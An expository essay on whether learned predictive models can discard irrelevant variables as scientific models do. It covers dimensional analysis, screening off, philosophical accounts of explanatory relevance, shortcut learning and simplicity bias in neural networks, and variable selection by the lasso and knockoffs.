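# Whether learned predictive models can discard irrelevant variables as scientific models do

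## What makes a variable irrelevant, and how does science leave it out?

The period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, depends on the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity, but not on the mass of the bob. A physicist who knows this can predict the period of a pendulum that nobody has built yet without knowing the bob's mass. Scientific models of other quantities also include a few variables that determine the quantity and leave out the rest. In machine learning, a training program adjusts the internal numbers of a general-purpose model until its outputs match a large set of recorded examples. The model may end up using any variable that improves the match, whether or not that variable affects the quantity being predicted. Whether learned models can leave out irrelevant variables, as the physicist leaves out the mass, depends first on what "irrelevant" means. The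 quantity that a model predicts is its *target*, written Y, and the variables it may use are its *inputs*, written X.

For the pendulum, units alone settle the matter. Suppose that the period T might depend on the length L, the acceleration due to gravity g and the mass m. T comes in seconds, L in metres, g in metres per second squared and m in kilograms. A physical law cannot depend on anyone's choice of units, so it must be a relation among combinations in which all the units cancel. Take a general product of powers, T^a · L^b · g^c · m^d. The seconds cancel if a − 2c = 0 and the metres if b + c = 0. The kilograms cancel only if d = 0, because nothing else on the list contains kilograms. Apart from its own powers, one combination survives:

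T · sqrt(g/L)

The ratio of the pendulum's period T to sqrt(L/g) has nothing left to depend on, so it must be a constant, C. Hence T = C · sqrt(L/g), which does not include the mass. This method, called dimensional analysis, rules out the mass without an experiment but cannot determine C. Newton's laws show that C is 2π for small swings, which gives a one-metre pendulum on Earth a period of 2.006 seconds.

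The result holds only for the candidate variables considered. Adding the density of the air, ρ, produces a second combination, m/(ρL³), which reintroduces the mass. A light bob does swing slightly differently in air from a heavy one of the same size, because of buoyancy and drag.

The list also left out the amplitude, the largest angle the pendulum reaches. An angle has no units, so an argument from units cannot rule it out. Amplitude does affect the period: compared with a very small swing, a swing of 10 degrees takes 0.19% longer and a swing of 60 degrees about 7% longer. Someone timing a playground swing with a wristwatch can ignore a difference of 0.19%, but in a clock it adds up to nearly three minutes a day. Whether amplitude is irrelevant therefore depends on how accurate the prediction has to be and what range of angles it has to cover. Most variables that scientific models leave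 out are likewise irrelevant only for a given accuracy and range of conditions.

### Three senses of irrelevance

In statistics, X is irrelevant to Y when learning X does not change the probabilities one should give to Y. If Z stands for whatever else one knows, the condition is

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z)

and statisticians say that X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. An input that meets the condition whatever other inputs go into Z is a *noise input*. The "whatever" is needed. Toss two coins and let Y be whether they match: either coin alone carries no information about Y, and the two together settle it.

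An experimenter can instead set X from outside and see whether Y changes. Setting a variable this way is called an *intervention*, and the philosopher James Woodward has built an account of causation on it. In *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), he says that X causes Y in given background circumstances if and only if some intervention that changes X from one value to another would change Y. If no such change to X would change Y, X has no effect on Y in those circumstances, however well it predicts Y.

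Finally, a variable may be informative by itself and become useless once one knows something else. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, borrowing a term from Hans Reichenbach, described this as *screening off*. Z screens off X from Y when

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y | X)

*Statistical Explanation* (Salmon, 1971) discusses the standard example, a barometer, at length. A storm is much more likely after a sudden drop in the barometer's reading, but the reading adds nothing for someone who already knows that the atmospheric pressure has fallen across the region. The reading also has no effect on the weather, since pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Temperature, by contrast, does affect a pendulum's period, because warming a metal rod lengthens it and slows the swing. Even so, anyone who has measured the rod's length can ignore the temperature.

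The barometer is a *spurious correlate* of the storm, an input that predicts the target in the available data without affecting it. Salmon mentions several ways this link can break elsewhere. The instrument may malfunction, the house may be tightly sealed, or the graduate students may be playing a joke. In machine learning terms, each house is an *environment*, a setting in which someone gathers data. Training a model on working barometers and then using it in the students' house creates a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data in use.

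A target's *Markov blanket* is a smallest set of variables that screens off all the others, so a forecaster who has it can ignore everything else. The blanket is easiest to see in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it affects directly. It contains the target's *causal parents* (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows into) and the children's other parents.

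The children's other parents belong there because they can change how strongly the children count as evidence. Woodward discusses a pigeon that pecks when it sees a red target or when somebody tickles it. Suppose an observer can see the pigeon but not the target, and has to guess whether the target is red. Pecking is evidence that it is, but learning that somebody tickled the pigeon weakens that evidence. Knowing about both the pecking and the tickling therefore helps the observer guess, although neither affects the target's colour.

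The variables that best predict an outcome are not necessarily the ones that cause it. Someone who wants to control the outcome may therefore keep different variables from someone who wants to forecast it, even if both discard everything irrelevant to their purpose. Researchers also usually do not know the graph, so they have to estimate the Markov blanket from finite data, using independence tests that cannot detect every form of dependence.

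### A few variables out of billions

Dimensional analysis began from a short list of variables, which an early investigator doesn't have. Wentworth (2021), in *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, imagines scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. It might depend on the hill's angle, the sled's weight, the weather, a curse, the phase of the moon or foxes running through the woods. There are billions of candidates. The scientists standardise what they can, and find that if they hold about a dozen things fixed, the sled reaches the same speed every time, within reasonable precision.

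No real hill is so well controlled, but Wentworth argues that the scientists have still learned something about all the variables they did not control. The speed stayed the same while the planets moved and the foxes ran, so those variables don't matter given the dozen that were controlled.

The argument has an exact form. For a target measured to a fixed number of digits, write H(Y | Z) for the uncertainty that remains about Y once one knows Z, and I(X; Y | Z) for the information that X would add. No variable can remove more uncertainty than there is:

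I(X; Y | Z) ≤ H(Y | Z)

If Z predicts Y perfectly, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is also zero for every X, including variables nobody has thought of.

When some variables predict an outcome approximately, the others are approximately irrelevant to it. If the dozen variables fix the speed to within 1%, everything else can affect only that last 1%. If they do so in only 99 runs out of 100, some unknown variable could still have a large effect in the remaining run. The argument also applies to noisy outcomes, if we predict their distribution. We can predict the distribution of several thousand die rolls without being able to predict any single roll, so no hidden variable matters to that distribution.

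Wentworth deals with one of the two gaps, the variable that everybody held constant by accident. If all the trials took place at ordinary air pressure, the scientists could predict the sled's speed perfectly and never discover that pressure affects it. Repeating the experiment somewhere else may expose such a variable; Wentworth recalls being surprised when he checked the pH of deionised water in Los Angeles. He argues that if a condition is the same in every laboratory, it is probably the same wherever people use sleds, so the model will work until somebody uses a sled somewhere very different, such as space. This is reasonable reassurance for ordinary use, but it doesn't cover conditions that no laboratory has tried.

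The other gap is that variables need not cause an outcome to predict it perfectly and leave nothing for other variables to add. A camera that timed the sled over its last metre would give the final speed without error, so by the same inequality the angle of the slope would count as irrelevant, even though it affects the speed. Wentworth's scientists avoid this mistake by setting the angle and the load themselves, which a model that learns from records of other people's sled rides cannot do.

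Wentworth argues that a dozen variables can be enough even if everything influences everything else, because most of those influences are indirect. Billions of things may influence the sled, the surface and the angle, but they influence the speed only through those three. Similarly, biologists sometimes report that almost any intervention on an organism, such as a drug or a change of diet, shifts the levels of most of its proteins. Reactions in a cell connect every protein to every other, but any one protein reacts directly with only a few. Wentworth gives two reasons why short lists of variables tend to exist. Things interact directly only with what is near them, and distant things influence them only through summary properties. For example, the pull of a faraway star depends on its total mass and not on the motion of the plasma inside it. He supports the claim with examples but has no count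 of cases.

He therefore advises scientists to look for the sources of unexplained variation, a search that researchers have also tried to automate, and to spend less effort testing isolated hypotheses. In his example, a biologist has genetically identical yeast cultures, some of which flourish while others die. After checking the position of the dishes, the order of preparation, mutations and much else, the biologist finds that starting with cells of the same replicative age removes most of the randomness. One reader of the essay objected that medical researchers usually want to know whether a single treatment helps with a single condition. This is a fair limit on the advice, since a trial can establish that a drug works while most of what determines recovery remains unknown.

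### The man on the pill and the hexed salt

Philosophers of science encountered irrelevant variables while trying to define explanation. On the account that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, to explain an event is to give a valid argument, from true premises that include a general law, that the event was to be expected. Salmon responded with arguments that fit this definition but explain nothing. In one, John Jones avoided pregnancy last year because he regularly took his wife's birth-control pills, and every man who does so avoids pregnancy. In another, which came from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, a sample of table salt dissolved in water because someone had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves in water. Predictions based on these rules would always be correct, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that the pills and the spell are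 irrelevant.

For Salmon, an attribute C is statistically irrelevant to B within a class of cases A when P(B | A, C) = P(B | A), that is, when adding C leaves the probability of B unchanged. The spell is irrelevant because salt dissolves as reliably without it. Hempel had required that no narrower class of cases give the event a different probability, but the class of hexed salt meets this requirement, since every subclass of it dissolves too. Salmon asked instead for the *broadest* homogeneous class, where homogeneous means that no further division changes the probability. Dividing salt into hexed and unhexed is therefore a mistake, because it narrows the class without changing the probability.

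Salmon also measured how much a good division gains. He assigned each case the probability that holds in its own homogeneous subclass, took the variance of those probabilities over all the cases, and multiplied it by four. He called the result the degree of inhomogeneity, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If half of a series of tosses use a two-headed coin and half a two-tailed one, the series scores 1, because knowing which coin was used determines the outcome of each toss. Table salt scores 0, so dividing samples by whether they were put under a spell gains nothing.

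On this account, irrelevance is always relative to a class. The pills are irrelevant among men but make a great difference among women, so a model of pregnancy that covers both sexes must keep the pills as an input and give them no weight for men.

The barometer was a harder case for Salmon because its reading does change the probability of a storm. His rule was that an attribute loses its explanatory value when another attribute screens it off, so atmospheric pressure displaces the barometer. But this works only because real barometers sometimes fail. If a barometer tracked the pressure without error, a drop in the reading and a drop in the pressure would make a storm equally probable. Neither would screen off the other, and we could not tell the symptom from the cause by statistics alone. Salmon later gave up the purely statistical account. According to Hitchcock, he had concluded by 1984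 that explanatory relevance is a causal notion that statistical relations alone cannot capture.

In *Depth*, a summary of his 2008 book of the same name, Strevens (2011) distinguishes the causal factors that affect *how* an event occurs from those that make a difference to *whether* it occurs, and keeps only the latter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes the procedure. One starts with premises from which the event follows, in a way that mirrors the causal process behind it, and then deletes or weakens each premise as long as the event still follows. For example, a full description of a stone hitting a window includes details that affect only the pattern of the fragments. The procedure removes those details because the window's breaking still follows from the weaker premise that the stone was heavy and fast enough. It also removes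 the spell from the explanation of why the hexed salt dissolves, since salt and water are sufficient.

Strevens uses the same idea to explain why scientists put known falsehoods into their models. The usual derivation of Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas varies inversely with its volume, treats the molecules as infinitely small, so that they never collide. Real molecules do collide, but their collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. The physicist shows the reader this by openly leaving them out.

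Stones and sonic booms both break windows, so without some limit, Strevens's procedure would weaken the premise to the claim that one or the other occurred. He therefore requires that the processes covered by a single premise be close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether physics offers an objective basis for judging this. It also reports Angela Potochnik's objection that ecologists apply the same predator–prey equations to very different organisms, and seem untroubled that these have little in common physically.

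By Woodward's test, the pills are irrelevant because the outcome would not change if Jones stopped taking them. His more original contribution concerns variables that do have an effect. Suppose that two sets of variables both affect an outcome. Woodward calls the second set *conditionally irrelevant* if, once an experimenter has fixed the values of the first, no change to the second that is consistent with those values makes any further difference to the outcome. This is screening off, with interventions in place of observed frequencies. In a gas, the positions and momenta of the molecules affect the large-scale behaviour, but given the temperature and the other thermodynamic variables, it does not matter which of the many compatible molecular arrangements the gas has. Woodward notes that this is almost but not quite true of gases, and that complete conditional irrelevance may be uncommon.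 *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows for partial cases, in which some of the lower-level details matter and others do not.

Franklin-Hall and Weslake object that a complete microscopic description would answer every question the temperature can answer about what would have happened under other conditions, and many more. They argue that, on Woodward's own principles, leaving out detail could only make an explanation worse. Woodward replies that an explanation has to be one that somebody can actually write down, and that where conditional irrelevance holds, the explanation by temperature is no worse than the microscopic one would be. This defence is modest, because it permits scientists to omit the molecules but gives no reason to do so to someone who could track every one. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, comes closer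 to giving a reason. He proposes measuring an explanation's depth by the range of circumstances it identifies as making no difference to the outcome. By that standard, understanding the pendulum includes knowing that the mass of the bob makes no difference, which readers would have to work out for themselves from a vast table of periods for every combination of mass and length.

### When a short list is not enough

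None of these accounts guarantees that a short list of variables exists. Woodward grants that an outcome may depend on a very large number of fine-grained variables, with no coarser ones to replace them. Several recent successes of complex models seem to involve outcomes like this. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites protein structure prediction and climate forecasting, and concludes that scientists should treat simplicity as one tool among several rather than as a general guide.

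"Parsimony" can refer to two different properties of a model. A model can be parsimonious in its components, meaning that it has few variables, causes or mechanisms, or in its constraints, meaning that it could fit only a narrow range of possible data. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components, but it is parsimonious in its constraints because its predictions are extremely precise and few other possible results would fit them.

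The distinction matters for the best-known evidence against simplicity. Statisticians long taught that a model with too many adjustable numbers will fit the noise in its data and then predict badly. Dubova and colleagues illustrate an exception, known as double descent, with data from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 3 predicts well, and so does one of degree 1,000. As the number of adjustable numbers grows, prediction error first rises and then falls again, apparently because common fitting methods tend to produce smooth solutions even without explicit instructions to do so. But the polynomial of degree 1,000 still has only one input, so the example shows that a flexible model can be accurate without settling whether a model can safely take in variables unrelated to its target. According to Dubova and colleagues, it is also an open question how well such models carry over to entirely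 new settings.

Some predictions require many variables. A protein's folded shape depends on much of a sequence that often runs to hundreds of amino acids, so a model that predicts the shape needs a long input. According to Dubova and colleagues, many models in psychology and the social sciences wrongly leave out the population, place and time of a study, which affect the results. Omitting a variable can also change the apparent role of those that remain. In one demonstration, the relation between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age on its box was positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the analysis included variables such as the number and weight of the pieces.

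In other cases, such as predicting whether offenders will reoffend or how the lives of children in fragile families will turn out, Dubova and colleagues find little evidence that complex models do better than simple ones that use a few of the most important variables. But neither outcome is close to perfectly predictable, so Wentworth's argument does not apply, and other, unmeasured variables may well matter.

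Leaving out too much can also make the mistake harder to notice. Dubova and colleagues describe a computer simulation in which artificial scientists who used their current, oversimplified models to choose experiments ended up with worse models than those who chose experiments at random. An experimenter who has dropped air pressure from the model of the sled has little reason to vary the pressure, but random experiments would sometimes vary it.

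## Why do models trained to predict use variables that do not matter?

A variable that has no effect on the target can still help a model fit its training examples. A noise input can help because, in any finite set of examples, it will correlate with the target to some extent by chance. A spurious correlate helps because it carries information about the target in the setting the examples come from. More examples weaken the chance correlations, but the spurious correlate stays predictive if the new examples come from the same setting.

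### Coincidence and correlation

Suppose that a target depends on one input and on some variation that nobody can predict, e:

Y = X1 + e

Suppose Y = X1 + e, where X1 and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction of Y from X1 is X1 itself, and its mean squared error is 1, the variance of e. Now suppose an analyst adds 50 noise inputs and chooses all 51 weights by least squares, which minimizes squared error on the training examples. With p inputs and n training examples, the expected mean squared error is (n − p)/n on the training examples and 1 + p/(n − p − 1) on new examples. With 100 training examples, these errors are 0.49 and 2.06. The weights on the noise inputs fit part of e in the training examples, which increases the error on new examples. With 10,000 training examples, those weights shrink towards zero and the error on new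 examples falls to 1.005.

Next, replace the 50 noise inputs with a single variable that the target affects, as a disease affects a symptom:

X2 = Y + h

Here h is another independent source of variation with variance 1. Changing X2 from outside would do nothing to Y. Least squares makes the remaining error uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations for the weights:

w1 + w2 = 1
w1 + 3·w2 = 2

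The 3 is the variance of X2 and the 2 is its covariance with Y. Both weights equal 0.5. The remaining error is 0.5·e − 0.5·h, whose variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half the error from using X1 alone. X2 alone also predicts better than X1 alone, with an error of 0.67, so an analyst who ranked the inputs by how well they predict would rank the effect above the cause.

The model with X2 and the model with 50 noise inputs look equally good on their training examples. The usual check in machine learning, testing a model on examples set aside at random, exposes the noise inputs but not X2. The error of the model with noise inputs jumps to 2.06, while the error of the model with X2 stays close to 0.5.

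Using X2 makes predictions worse only when the setting changes. If the variance of h rises to 10, the fitted model's error becomes 0.25 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, while the error from using X1 alone is still 1. X2 is still useful in the new setting, where an analyst who refitted the weights would give it 1/11 and reach an error of 0.91. The fitted model does worse because it keeps the weight that was right for the old setting. An analyst with data from two settings could have seen that the right weight varies.

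In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt similarly distinguishes overfitting, where noise drives the estimate because there is too little data, from errors that persist with plenty of data because the best-fitting model differs from one situation to another. His example of the second is a straight line fitted to part of a curve. The slope depends on which part of the curve the data came from, no matter how many points there are.

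### Badly measured causes

X2 was useful because the target affects it. A variable that the target doesn't affect can also become useful if the relevant variable is badly measured. For example, temperature affects a pendulum's period by changing the length of its rod, so it helps predict the period when the rod has been measured only roughly, but can be ignored when the exact length is known.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, work this out for two inputs that share a common cause, where only one of them affects the target. If the analyst observes that input exactly, it screens off the other, which gets a weight of zero. Now add measurement error with variance m to the relevant input. If every other variance and coefficient in their model is 1, the weights become

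3/(3 + 2m) for the relevant input
m/(3 + 2m) for its correlate

With m = 1 the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and as m grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Collecting more examples with the same poor instrument changes neither weight. The extreme case of poor measurement is a variable missing from the data altogether. In Steinhardt's example, shoppers like cold drinks on warm days, but the records leave out the weather. Any recorded variable that follows the temperature will then seem to explain what people buy.

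Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network's imperfect internal summary of a text has the same effect as measurement error, even though the words themselves are recorded exactly. In earlier work, Kaushik and others found that a simple classifier of film reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive, though both describe a genre. In the later study, the researchers replaced the words that people had marked as the reasons for a rating with random ones, and accuracy fell by about 11% on film reviews and 29% on Yelp reviews. When they replaced the unmarked words instead, accuracy fell by about 10% on film reviews but rose by 1.5% on Yelp. The pattern fits their account, although they describe extending their two-variable algebra to real text as speculative.

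### When the training data cannot decide

In the examples so far, the training data favoured one set of weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where the data do not favour one set. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that predict equally well on new examples from the training setting.

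Suppose another input, X3, always equals X1 in the training data. Any weights on X1 and X3 that add up to 1 then give the same error, 1. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps from a random starting point, will settle on the pair nearest to where it began. If X3 later varies independently of X1, with the same variance, the error stays at 1 for a model with all its weight on X1, but rises to 1.5 for a model that split the weight evenly and to 3 for one with all its weight on X3.

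D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failures, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks because the marks carried information missing from the image. A structural failure should appear in every accurate model trained on the same data. The researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random steps in training), and found that they behaved differently when tested under changed conditions. They found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Repairing the two kinds of failure affects accuracy differently. Dropping X2 doubles the error in the training setting, whereas choosing X1 over X3 does not increase it, but the reason for that choice has to come from outside the data.

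Robert Geirhos and colleagues had already named the wider problem *shortcut learning* in 2020. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data by relying on a spurious correlate. D'Amour and colleagues credit them with observing that many rules can score well in the training setting while only some match the solution the designers intended, and that details of the training procedure can influence which rule a model learns. Other researchers have since worked out how those details influence what the model learns.

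### Simple features come first

A rule based only on colour can distinguish white swans from bears in most photographs, but it fails on polar bears. A rule based on shape makes fewer mistakes but is harder to compute. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) asked which kind of rule neural networks learn when both are available. They counted how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as a feature allows, and treated features that need fewer pieces as simpler.

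In one experiment, each of 50,000 training images combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test images. When they shuffled the digits, the networks scored 0.5, no better than guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the vehicles, the score stayed at 1, which showed that the networks used only the digits.

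Such a *simplicity bias* can also reduce accuracy in the training setting. In artificial data where the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%, the networks still relied on the simple one. Combining several networks did not help. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They aimed to define the bias and establish it rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

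*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) objects that simplicity explains what a network learns early in training, but not why it fails to learn the better feature later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) offers a possible answer. Its target depends on whether two inputs differ, so, as with the two coins, neither is informative alone. A third input agrees with the target in all but a small fraction λ of the examples.

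At first every example has about the same influence on the weights, and the weight on the third input grows exponentially from a large head start. Soon the network uses that input to classify nearly every example. But under the usual training loss, an example has less influence the more confidently the network gets it right. Nearly all the examples now have almost no influence, so the network stops making progress on the pair of inputs that determines the target.

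LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this for two-layer networks in which λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut holds and to 0% where it fails, even with enough examples to learn the target had there been no shortcut. When exceptions are more common, their simulated networks do learn the pair, but keep the shortcut in a separate group of units. In a simplified version with one unit, the useful signal grows at the rate

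2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is 0.40 when 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states that no generic solution to simplicity bias is known. It proposes training a network, identifying the main directions in its weights, and training again with those directions blocked, so the network has to use other features.

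### Small weights and large margins

Simplicity cannot explain every shortcut, since networks also use shortcuts when the relevant feature is just as simple and predicts perfectly. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) looks for the cause in classifiers that add up weighted inputs and answer according to the sign of the total. An example's *margin* is the size of that total, counted as negative if the answer is wrong. If such a classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent on the usual loss approaches the *max-margin* solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This solution tends to use any input that can increase the margins substantially with only a small weight.

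In a set of photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Nagarajan and colleagues observed in standard image data that the weights needed to separate two classes by their relevant features grow with the number of examples, perhaps because larger sets include harder cases. A classifier that uses the background for the many typical photographs needs shape only for the few exceptions, so its weights can be smaller overall. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to classify everything by shape. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight is at least 1 − 2·sqrt(r). When r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so changing a cow's background from grass to sand reduces its margin by at least 1.2, and a cow that had a margin of 1 is misclassified as a camel.

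Gradient descent can also leave weight on the background even when the max-margin solution puts none there. Its earliest steps weight each input by how often it agrees with the label, and later steps correct this very slowly. After t steps, the background's share has fallen roughly as 1/ln t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Researchers tested this by copying the typical examples until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the spurious feature, even though the copies added no new information.

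Puli and colleagues showed that the max-margin solution can rely on a shortcut even when another input predicts the label perfectly. They gave a linear classifier one input that always equalled the label, a shortcut that was ten times larger but agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise inputs. After training on 1,000 examples, it classified all of them correctly. On data where the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, although using the perfect input alone would have given 100%. Because the shortcut was large, a small weight on it was enough to classify most of the training examples correctly, and the classifier memorised the exceptions with the help of coincidental patterns in the noise inputs. With unlimited examples, the noise inputs could no longer fit every exception, and the max-margin solution would use the perfect input alone.

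If large margins cause the problem, training for equal margins should help. Puli and colleagues prove that equal margins leave weight only on the perfect input in this linear task when there are fewer inputs than examples. They also trained models to classify photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background is a shortcut, using four losses that discourage large margins. The lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. The researchers suggest that high learning rates, meaning larger steps in training, sometimes have the same effect by keeping margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links high learning rates to less reliance on shortcuts.

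### When more data help

More data can therefore cure some shortcuts as well as noise. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for when this happens. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A candidate model costs L bits to describe, plus D bits for each of N examples to correct its predictions. A complex model that uses the relevant feature beats a simple shortcut once

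N > (L_relevant − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_relevant)

If the relevant feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the model switches from the shortcut to the relevant feature at 100,000 examples. This assumes the relevant feature predicts better than the shortcut in the training data. If a more complex rule predicts even better by using clues to the environment each example came from, the model will switch from the relevant feature to that rule, given enough data.

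The researchers tested both cases with networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. In one case, the digit's colour was a simple shortcut, and larger training sets shifted the networks from colour to shape. In the other, a faint pattern at the edge of the image identified the environment, but using it meant memorising many patterns. Networks relied on shape with moderate-sized training sets and switched to the patterns with larger ones. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Features are seldom as separable in practice as they were in these images, but the result explains why extra data do not remove X2 from the worked example. The model that uses X2 is the most accurate one available in the training setting, so more data from that setting can only favour it.

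### If the setting never changes

Someone who only wants forecasts could argue that the model should use X2. In a setting that never changes, using X2 halves the error, and dropping it brings no benefit. Using it still helps after a modest change, since the fitted model does better than X1 alone until the variance of h reaches 3. Non-causal correlations can also be stable. One reader of Steinhardt's essay gave the example of siblings' eye colours, which stay correlated even though neither affects the other.

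Arguments against using spurious correlates depend on the correlation failing in some environment. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) argues that a model trained in a single environment will use these correlates and then fail elsewhere, however much data it has. He defines a spurious feature as one whose relation to the target differs in some environment, and he judges a model by its performance in its worst environment. A forecaster who will never encounter that environment can therefore accept his theorem and still use the feature.

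This reply applies only to correlates that add information. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the shortcut added none because another input already gave the answer. Their classifier was right on about 90% of new cases where the shortcut held and about 30% where it failed. If the shortcut holds as often as it did in training, nine times in ten, overall accuracy is about 84%, while using the other input alone would give 100%.

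## Can statistical selection find the variables to drop?

An analyst can try to identify irrelevant inputs and drop them, instead of relying on training to ignore them. The direct way is to fit a model to every subset of the inputs and choose the smallest subset that predicts as well as the full set. According to *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006), standard methods of this kind find the right subset given enough data, but take too long with even a moderate number of inputs. The 51 inputs in the earlier example have more than two quadrillion subsets. Statisticians have therefore developed faster procedures and tried to determine what errors they make.

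### A penalty that sets weights to zero

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, fits a linear model but adds a penalty for the size of its weights. It chooses the weights that minimise

½ · (mean squared error) + λ · (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wp|)

The analyst sets λ. At zero the lasso is ordinary least squares, and at a high enough value every weight is zero.

A one-input example shows why the lasso makes some weights exactly zero. If the input has variance 1 and its least-squares weight z is positive, the objective for a positive weight w is ½(w − z)² + λw plus a constant, and its slope is w − z + λ. If z is larger than λ, the minimum is at w = z − λ. Otherwise, the slope is positive for every positive w, so the best weight is zero. With a squared penalty, ½λw², the minimum is at z/(1 + λ), which is not zero because moving w slightly above zero improves the fit by more than it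 adds to the penalty. With λ = 0.3, a least-squares weight of 0.1 becomes 0 under the lasso and 0.077 under the squared penalty.

With several inputs, the lasso drops an input if its covariance with the remaining error lies between −λ and λ. In the earlier example with 50 noise inputs and 100 training examples, the noise inputs typically have chance covariances of about 0.1, so λ = 0.3 would exclude all or nearly all of them. It would also reduce the weight on the relevant input from 1 to about 0.7. The error on new examples would be about 1.1, compared with 2.06 for least squares.

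This reduction in the relevant weights can also make the lasso select the wrong inputs. Suppose that

Y = X1 + X2 + e

where X1 and X2 are independent with variance 1. A third input, X3, also has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, but does not affect Y. If the lasso dropped X3, it would give X1 and X2 weights of 1 − λ, which would leave an error of λX1 + λX2 + e. The covariance of that error with X3 is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. Since this is more than λ, the lasso selects X3. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, it gives X1 and X2 weights of 0.857 and X3 a weight of 0.071, even though X1 and X2 together screen off X3 from the target. Lowering the penalty shrinks the weight on X3 but does not remove it until λ reaches zero, and without a penalty every input in a finite dataset gets some weight.

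Zhao and Yu named the general requirement the *irrepresentable condition*. Take an irrelevant input and predict it from the relevant ones by least squares, which gives the coefficients a1 to aq. The condition is that, for every irrelevant input,

|a1 · sign(w1) + … + aq · sign(wq)| < 1

where each sign is +1 or −1 according to whether the relevant input's true weight is positive or negative. In the example the sum is 1.2. If X2 lowered the target instead of raising it, the sum would be zero and the lasso could drop X3. For a fixed set of inputs, Zhao and Yu proved that when the sum exceeds 1, the probability of selecting exactly the right inputs does not approach 1 at any penalty, however much data there is. When the condition holds with some margin, a suitable penalty does make the probability approach 1.

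They also drew correlations at random to see how often the condition holds. With 32 inputs, it held in 83% of draws when 4 inputs were relevant and in 22% when 8 were. With 256 inputs, 64 of them relevant, it never held in 1,000 draws. Real inputs may satisfy the condition more or less often than random ones, and an analyst cannot check it without already knowing which inputs are relevant. One remedy worked in their simulations: using the lasso for a first pass, then searching subsets of the inputs it selected. With enough data and a light enough penalty, the first pass includes all the relevant inputs and some extra ones.

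A proof that a method finds exactly the right inputs also gives no information about a list that is slightly wrong. In the National Academies' *Refining the Concept of Scientific Inference When Working with Big Data* (2017), the statistician Daniela Witten calls this kind of guarantee all-or-nothing and says its assumptions certainly do not hold in practice. She would not tell a biologist that a network of thousands of links between genes was entirely correct, and she recommends treating such results as hypotheses to test.

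### Fake inputs as controls

Many researchers would accept a list of selected inputs that is mostly right. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those a procedure selects, counted as zero if it selects none. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) showed how to keep this rate at or below a chosen level q. The method adds to the data a fake copy of each input, called a knockoff. The copy has the same correlations with the other inputs as the original, but the analyst generates it without looking at the target, so it adds no information about the target beyond what the real inputs carry. A procedure that selects many copies is probably selecting many irrelevant originals too.

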